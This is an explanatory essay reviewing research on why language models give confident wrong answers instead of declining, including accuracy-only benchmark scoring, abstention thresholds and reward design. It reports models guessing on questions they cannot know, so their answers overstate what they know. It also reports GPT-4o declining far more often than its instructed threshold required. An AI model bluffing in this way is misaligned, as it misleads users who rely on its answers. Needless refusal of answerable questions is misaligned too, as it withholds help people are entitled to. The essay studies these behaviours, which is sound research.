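In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, ranging from high-school to doctoral level. They recorded wrong answers separately from responses that reached "no conclusion". The usual reason given for reaching no conclusion was that the model couldn't read an image or that the question relied on an earlier one, which was missing because the researchers asked each question on its own. The category therefore mixes defective questions with questions that a better model could answer.

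GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, allow a comparison of sizes within one release. Nano, the smallest, got 49 questions right and 19 wrong, and reached no conclusion on 5. Mini got 51 right and 19 wrong, with no conclusion on 3. The full model got 54 right and 18 wrong, with no conclusion on 1. The larger models abstained less, but mostly because they answered more questions correctly. The differences are only a few questions, so chance could account for much of this.

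Changes between releases were larger and less favorable. From Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6, responses without a conclusion fell from 12 to 5, while right answers rose from 47 to 50 and wrong ones from 14 to 18. The change from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was bigger. GPT-5 got 49 right and 7 wrong, reached no conclusion on 14 and gave no response to 3. GPT-5.4 answered 16 more questions, with a net increase of 5 right answers and 11 wrong ones, roughly what a model would get by guessing among three or four options.

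Grok 4.3 had the highest accuracy, 78%, and always gave an answer. According to McGee and colleagues, seven questions on the high-school exam depended on results from an earlier question and had no answer on their own. At most three of the seven were short-answer questions, so Grok chose an option for at least four questions it had no way to work out.

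## Why scoring rules reward guessing

On the statistics exams, Grok 4.3 could not lower its score by choosing an option for questions it couldn't work out. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way, and that this is why models still give confident wrong answers after years of work on the problem.

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech released *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. According to the paper, pretraining produces a model that states some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Further training could replace those falsehoods with "I don't know". But developers compare models on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training a model to do well on those tests also trains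 it to guess.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with judging whether a statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A raw model gives every piece of text a probability, so anyone can use it as a judge by accepting statements whose probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid responses, then

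model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how well the model's probabilities match the training text. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If the judge misclassifies 20% of birthday statements, the model will give a wrong date at least 39.5% of the time, minus δ.

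The judge's error rate is the average of the share of errors it accepts and the share of valid text it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/*E*, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. The model also produces rejected text as often as the training text contains it, to within δ. There are few valid statements and each rejected one has a low probability, so nearly all of that output must be errors. Adding the shares of the model's output that are accepted and rejected errors gives the inequality.

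A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its output is nothing like the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

It is hard to tell whether a birthday is correct because birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues extend a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a raw model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items seen only once so far. About a fifth of birthday questions should therefore concern people whose birthdays did not appear in the model's training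 data, and a raw model will tend to give a date anyway because text about birthdays usually contains one.

The guarantee is weak without a lot of data, because the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. That is about 12 percentage points with a million examples, which cuts the guaranteed 20% to about 8%, and about 1.5 points with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated method can get its error rate down to about the share of facts that appear once in the training data, so the bound can't be much higher.

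A better model can avoid some errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and gets the count right. But reasoning can't recover a person's birthday if it was never in the training text.

Such a model can still decline. A program that has a database of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. The pretraining argument therefore explains where errors come from but not why they remain after later training.

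### When a guess pays

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including declining, scores 0, then a model whose best answer has a chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average by answering. Guessing is therefore better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that declines whenever it is unsure with an otherwise identical one that always guesses, and find that the one that guesses scores higher.

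If a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A test designer who wants answering to be worthwhile only when *p* is above a threshold *t* sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the results for a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score from answering | Better choice |
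|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Decline |

Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in AA-Omniscience's net score. The 2025 paper gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

Accuracy-only scoring rewards blind guessing far more on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended questions about obscure facts. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, and deducting a third of a point for each error would reduce that average to zero. A random guess at someone's birthday earns only about 0.003 points on average under accuracy-only scoring.

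### Whether a model can tell when it is likely to be right

Under accuracy-only scoring, a model doesn't need to estimate *p*, because answering is the best policy whatever *p* is. When scoring penalizes errors, a model benefits from declining selectively only if it can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right when it answers all of them. If it can't tell the questions apart, it should decline everything at *t* = 0.9 and score zero. If it can separate the half it answers with 95% accuracy from the half it answers with 25% accuracy, it should answer only the first half, for an average of 0.25 points per question over the whole test.

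In a Google DeepMind experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. They estimated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, a right answer had higher rescaled confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B the figure was 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

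GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. The researchers then added a fifth option for declining, told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. With these changes, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. It was therefore able to decline, although it had declined only 1% of the open-answer versions in OpenAI's own 2024 test.

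GPT-4o didn't decline very well, though. If it had skipped the same number of questions at random, it would have got about 28% right and 16% wrong, so its choices were only slightly better than chance. Its net score fell from 27 to 17, and declining this way would have raised the score only if each error lost at least about 1.5 points. Its probabilities predicted which answers were right much better than its decisions to decline did.

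### Telling models which threshold to use

In another phase of the experiment, the researchers gave the models an explicit threshold, varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They prompted each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice.

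GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. But it was far more cautious than the instructions required. The next table uses the curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its behaviour, leaving out a small adjustment for question difficulty.

| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline |
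|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 90% | Above 100%, so it mostly declined however confident it was |

A model that followed the instructions exactly would have the same number in both columns. A fitted curve is least reliable at the ends, but the gap between the columns is also wide in the middle. Kumaran and colleagues think GPT-4o may have treated errors as worse than unnecessary refusals. The oracle probably contributed to the gap, because passing a question to something that knows the answer is more attractive than leaving it blank for zero points.

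The same prompt hardly affected Gemma 3 27B. It declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold, but not that it would do so with ordinary wording. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the earlier phase.

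Only DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model gave roughly equal weight to its own confidence and the threshold stated in the prompt. GPT-4o and Qwen's 80-billion-parameter model gave more weight to their confidence, and Gemma gave more weight to the threshold. Models can evidently use a stated threshold without special training, but none of these four is a reasoning model, and how closely they follow the threshold depends on the model and the phrasing.

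### Whether developers train for accuracy

The step from test scores to model behaviour is the least well supported part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA and SWE-bench, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench checks whether a model's software fix passes the software's tests. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a "fair" response that contains made-up claims.

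This survey shows how the field compares models, but developers don't publish the rewards they use in training. Three of the researchers behind the paper by Kalai and colleagues work for a company that trains such models, yet the paper reports no measurements of that training. In a talk about the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The closest evidence is a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-4. The raw model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Rewards based only on accuracy could cause this, but so could human raters who mark down hedging. Experiments that change only the reward are a better test.

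A critic could accept the mathematics and still object that every developer faces the same benchmarks. If accuracy-only scoring makes models guess, Claude and GPT models should guess about equally often, but in 2025 the Claude models declined far more of the same factual questions. Google also nearly halved its wrong answers on AA-Omniscience between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the mainstream tests' scoring had not changed.

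Scoring rules give only a weak incentive to guess when the guesses are usually wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted about twice as many SimpleQA questions as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but got only 2 more right out of every 100 asked. Companies that want fewer wrong answers can therefore have their models decline obscure questions with very little loss of accuracy, even if the benchmarks don't change. Declining lowers scores more on multiple-choice tests.

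I think this answer convincingly defends the explanation, but it weakens the case for part of the remedy. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't be enough while the main tests reward guessing. Google's result suggests that a developer can make a lot of progress on factual questions before the main tests change.

### What the argument implies about size

Accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing regardless of model size, so we should expect developers' training to push small and large models alike towards answering everything. This fits the results for o3 and o4-mini, which both answered at least 99% of SimpleQA. The scoring argument could explain why tuned models might attempt more questions than raw ones, but not why a larger tuned model would attempt more than a smaller one.

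Kalai and colleagues' argument applies only loosely even to the comparison with raw models, because they analyse plausible responses and mostly set nonsense aside. Much of the raw models' avoidance in the *Nature* study was irrelevant text, which their argument doesn't cover.

When wrong answers are penalized, a model's size affects whether it should answer, because larger models tend to be right more often. Suppose a large model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a small model has a 10% chance, and both answer only when their chance is above 50%. The large model answers everything, getting 70 right and 30 wrong, and the small one declines everything. The incorrect share of non-correct responses is 100% for the large model and 0% for the small one, even though the large model made the best possible decisions and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 40, compared with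 zero. Some of the rise in that share among larger models, in the *Nature* study and on AA-Omniscience, could therefore happen even if every model judged its chances perfectly.

Under the pretraining argument, size also has a limited role. A larger model may store more of what it reads and make fewer errors like miscounting letters, but size doesn't help with a fact missing from the training text. A small model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations.

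### Writing the penalty into the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the questions in existing benchmarks. The sentence would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and would state the penalty for a mistake and the score for "I don't know". Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for errors and explained the rule in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues have since called this approach an "open rubric" in the abstract of a talk Vempala gave in May 2026.

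"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to suit it. A model tuned for a 1-point penalty will answer when it is 60% sure, and will score badly on a test that deducts 9 points per error. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by changing how often it declines. The AA-Omniscience prompt does this only partly, since it says that declining is better than being wrong but not by how much.

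Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to follow one on tests and still guess in almost every conversation. Kalai and colleagues allow for the threshold to go in the system message, so a company could set 90% for a medical product without asking patients to type it. Someone still has to choose the default for everyone else, and the right penalty for an error differs between a pub quiz and a drug dose.

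Web search lets a model look up many of the facts it would otherwise have to guess. But when the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than declining on a test that counts only correct answers.

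## Training experiments and evidence from inside the models

In the *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers encouraged wrong answers by penalizing hedged replies in training, and they criticize the aim of building models that are "never evasive". The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used it about harmful requests rather than hard questions. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial topics, and one objectionable request could leave it giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to human feedback in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

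Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests but explain why. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful responses according to a short list of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using similar principles, and the researchers trained the assistant to give responses like the preferred ones.

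The "never evasive" aim therefore concerned avoiding questions on ethical grounds, and in this case human feedback had made the model more evasive. Training against evasive refusals might also discourage "I don't know", but the paper is weak evidence of that. Anthropic's models declined far more factual questions than OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, and BLOOMz lost much of its avoidance without any human feedback. Experiments that change one part of the training and then count abstentions are better evidence.

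### Training on answers the model does not know

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions paired with correct answers, and some of those answers were not in the text the model learned from. The model has no basis for the answer, so training on the pair may teach it to produce a specific name or date whether or not it has one. Gekhman and colleagues raised this possibility in the title of a 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

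In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on the correct answers to questions from CRAG, a factual test. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly from memory, got 44.5% wrong and declined the rest. Afterwards, it answered every question and got 28.9% right and 71.1% wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers rose from 48.1% to 75.7%. The researchers think the likely cause is training on answers that the models did not know.

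Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because they did not train one model on familiar facts and another on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuning also cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from 83% to 16%, perhaps because training on short factual answers taught the model to skip the intermediate steps.

Developers can instead replace the training answers a model doesn't know with "I don't know". To find these questions, Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and relabelled it if none was correct. This method, called R-Tuning, cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG to 39.5%, but its correct answers also fell, to 25.8%. On the school maths problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91% and got only 2% right, because it had learned to decline even problems it could have solved.

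### Rewarding only correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used this method to train four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing.

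The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: maths word problems, general questions such as "where are all aliens located?", and competition problems that a model had altered to make them unsolvable. Refusals fell for every model on every set, even though each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

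In a second version of the training, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make these by removing a necessary detail or making it vague. One original problem gives the average of a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 after one number is erased. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has more than one possible answer. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture answered "I don't know".

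Each cell in the table gives the result after ordinary training, followed by the result after training with 10% unsolvable problems.

| Model | Refused, unsolvable word problems | Refused, unanswerable general questions | Correct, primary-school maths | Correct, 2023 competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (raw) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
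| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B (raw) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The loss of correct answers was mostly 5 points or less, but it reached 10 points on the competition set, which has only 40 problems. The loss grew with the share of unsolvable problems. At a 50% share, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for the raw Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The 1.5B model hardly changed at a 10% share but refused about 90% of unanswerable questions at 30%.

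The paper claims that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but its tests don't show that. Refusing a solvable problem still received no reward, the same as a wrong answer, so training gave the models no incentive to decline a hard problem that had an answer. All three refusal tests use questions that nobody could answer. The results show that a small change in the reward can restore abstention on defective questions, but not whether it does the same on questions like those in the *Nature* study.

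Some of the training problems were also faulty. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had not produced a proper unsolvable problem, so the training sometimes rewarded "I don't know" on problems that did not warrant it.

### Making "I don't know" worth more than an error

TruthRL tests the remedy for hard questions more directly, because it scores a refusal differently from a wrong answer on every question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. This is the net score from the first section, used as a training signal.

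The training method, GRPO, has the model generate a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", an accuracy-only reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under TruthRL's reward, "I don't know" scores above the average in such a group and becomes more likely.

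The average reward in a mixed group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. "I don't know" earns 0, so it beats the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore pushes the model to decline a question if more than half of its attempts are wrong. A one-point penalty for wrong answers sets the same 50% threshold for a test-taker.

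Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on CRAG questions and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets for models answering from memory. The accuracy-only reward gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted 1 for anything else. The declined column is 100% minus the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
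|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the original tuning | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Accuracy-only reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None beyond the original tuning | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Accuracy-only reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This comparison tests the scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues, because the starting model, data and method were the same and only the reward differed. With the accuracy-only reward, the models answered nearly every question, and with TruthRL's reward they declined half or more. The TruthRL-trained Llama gave about 1 fewer correct answer per 100 questions than its starting model, and about 6 fewer than the version trained only for accuracy. For Qwen, the differences were 4 and 10.

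On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama could answer, the accuracy-only model was wrong nearly every time. The TruthRL model declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong.

The reward for saying "I don't know" determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns *r*, then answering has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of being right. Answering is better when *p* is above a threshold of (1 + *r*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with three values of *r* and tested it on CRAG with documents from a search. The table also lists the threshold for each value, calculated from this formula.

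| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising *r* from −0.5 to 0 removed about 7 wrong answers and only 1 right answer per 100 questions. Raising it again removed fewer than 4 wrong answers and 6 right ones per 100. The second increase makes sense only if one considers a wrong answer considerably worse than a missed one.

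This training also depends on an accurate grader. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged the answers with a rule-based program, Llama answered 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and declined the rest. The program presumably marked many right answers wrong because of their wording, which would have made declining the best policy.

### Successors in 2026

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University retested TruthRL's reward and found a larger drawback. They trained the same two models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and compared TruthRL's reward with an accuracy-only reward and their own. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on other questions from the same set.

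| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original tuning | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

With TruthRL's reward, Qwen2.5 7B declined 83% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to early training, when most of the groups of responses that affect whether the model learns to decline contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", and so always favour declining. In small-batch runs, the model soon declined every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

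KARL's reward for "I don't know" depends on the group of responses to the question. If at least one is right, the question counts as solvable, and "I don't know" loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If none is right, "I don't know" earns a point. In a first stage, the researchers also use an accuracy-only reward on half of the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to decline.

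When the first stage rewarded only accuracy, the model stopped answering "I don't know" altogether. The second stage couldn't bring that answer back, because there were no abstentions left to reward. Training hard for accuracy first may therefore make abstention difficult to restore later with this kind of method.

Gao and colleagues present KARL as reducing errors while maintaining accuracy, and it does both relative to the original model. Compared with accuracy-only training, it produces nearly 14 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Compared with training on TruthRL's reward, KARL produces more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score on these questions is higher as long as the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5 points.

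KARL's definition of "solvable" may account for some of its extra errors. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least one right answer in a group of eight attempts about 57% of the time. Training will then penalize the model for declining a question it usually gets wrong.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. It raises the reward for declining as the estimated chance of success falls, and lowers it when the model starts declining too much. In *TIAR* (2026), the user chooses a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and "I don't know" earns 2*t* − 1. By the formula above, *t* is the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile, so the method trains a model to follow the kind of stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues want in test questions.

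### Model size under the same reward

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cuts wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. TruthRL's experiments show the effect of model size when the reward stays the same. The next table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on CRAG, with documents retrieved by search. The shares of correct and declined responses, and the share of non-correct responses that were incorrect, are calculated from the published scores.

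| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Incorrect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 45.1% | 45.4% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 7B | Original | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% | 75% |
| 32B | Original | 56.2% | 27.1% | 16.7% | 62% |
| 3B | TruthRL | 38.1% | 16.2% | 45.7% | 26% |
| 7B | TruthRL | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% | 35% |
| 32B | TruthRL | 58.2% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 44% |

Before the new training, larger models had a lower incorrect share, contrary to the trend in the *Nature* study. After the training, they had a higher one, consistent with that study. Both halves of the table cover the same models and questions, so size alone can't determine the direction of the trend.

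After training, the 32B model gave only 2 more wrong answers per 100 questions than the 3B model and 20 more right ones, so its higher incorrect share also doesn't mean that it became careless. As the scoring argument implies, a model that is right more often should decline less. Three models from one family, all given documents to read, are too few to support a general claim, but they show that the incorrect share can rise even when training strongly discourages guessing.

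### Familiar names

Other research examines the calculations that produce a model's output. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model can have a default "can't answer" response, which makes it decline questions about unfamiliar people. Recognizing a familiar name suppresses this default, and the model answers.

This works well if a familiar name usually comes with the relevant facts. But suppose the training text often mentioned a researcher without giving her birthday. Her name would switch off the default, and the model would output a date it had no basis for.

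Size could matter through this mechanism because a larger model probably recognizes more names, so it would suppress the default more often. Its extra answers would mostly be right if its knowledge of facts about those people grew correspondingly, but it would make more errors of this kind if its recognition of names grew faster. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing models of different sizes on facts about people whose names they all recognize.

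### The margin between answering and declining

In a second study of models' internals, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why a model answers an unanswerable question even when its internal calculations contain signs that it should not.

Before a model outputs its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one that it will decline. For example, if "The" scores 12 and "Unsure" scores 9, the margin is +3. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full response 97.6% of the time.

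The researchers measured this margin in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three tests. The first has questions with no definite answer, and the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer. The third has multi-step questions, and for these the researchers removed a document needed to reach the answer.

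The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive, meaning the model would answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also wrongly declined about 32% of the answerable questions, so their problem was not simply a bias toward answering.

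### Which components decide

A model processes text through a sequence of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from these components, so the researchers could ask which ones matter.

They gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero, and left the model itself unchanged. The procedure had three steps:

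- They first adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
- Starting from that setting, they added a pressure that pushed every gate open.
- They returned to the same setting and added the opposite pressure, pushing every gate closed.

Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed, so those components made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues call a component answer-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. Together, these made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components, with a range of 2.0% to 11.8% across models.

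The answer-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers. The margin rose towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, both for questions the models rightly declined and for those they wrongly answered. For the rightly declined questions, it then fell sharply below zero. For the wrongly answered ones, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late and too little to change the outcome.

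Experiments that changed the strength of the components partly support this account. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but unnecessary refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answer-promoting components had the opposite effects. Some wrong answers remained even when the abstention-promoting components were strengthened a thousandfold, whereas strengthening the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated the refusals.

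Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. Removing the answer-promoting components also made them answer more often, with changes from declining to answering outnumbering the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%. The margin then became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these early components both push toward an answer and carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question. Early commitment followed by weak correction describes the timing well but simplifies what the components do.

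### Using the signal

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using only the contributions of the components they had identified. The models' own margins led to the right decision on 69.2% of questions, and the added network raised this to 81.4%. Unnecessary refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network that used the same number of randomly chosen components gained almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which components were used.

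The comparison with the models' own decisions somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the network had labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions from the same tests. HaMI, an existing detector that also trains on internal activity, averaged 79.2%, so using the circuit added about 2 points. On two tests that the network had not seen, its average gain over the models' own decisions was 6.9 points. Still, a simple calculation on a few dozen internal values recovered many correct decisions that the models did not make on their own, so the information was present but the models used it poorly.

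### Whether larger models lose the signal

The study pairs a smaller and a larger model from each family. The separation column gives the chance that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one, averaged over the three main tests. The last column shows how often each model's margin led to the right decision on SelfAware, a test that Nguyen and colleagues set aside to check whether their results carried over.

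| Family | Sizes | Separation, smaller → larger | Right decisions on SelfAware, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B, 9B | 73% → 80% | 64% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B | 72% → 85% | 64% → 71% |
| Llama 3 | 3B, 8B | 69% → 78% | 66% → 66% |
| Ministral | 3B, 14B | 79% → 85% | 70% → 71% |
| Phi-4 | 4B, 14B | 78% → 83% | 72% → 70% |

In all five families, the larger model separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, as larger Qwen models did in the robot study described earlier. On SelfAware, though, the larger model's decisions about whether to answer were better in Gemma, slightly better in Ministral, about equally good in Llama, and worse in Qwen and Phi. A model can separate questions well and still decide badly if its margin crosses zero in the wrong place for a given set of questions.

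Size therefore doesn't seem to remove the information a model needs to decline. When a larger model answers more questions than it should, a more likely explanation is that its training struck a poor balance between answering and declining. This fits the TruthRL experiments, where changing the reward moved that balance by dozens of points in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues' main evidence comes from instruction-tuned models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it can't show what tuning did to the signal or whether the pattern holds in the largest commercial models. They also studied only questions with no supported answer, not obscure facts that a model may or may not know.
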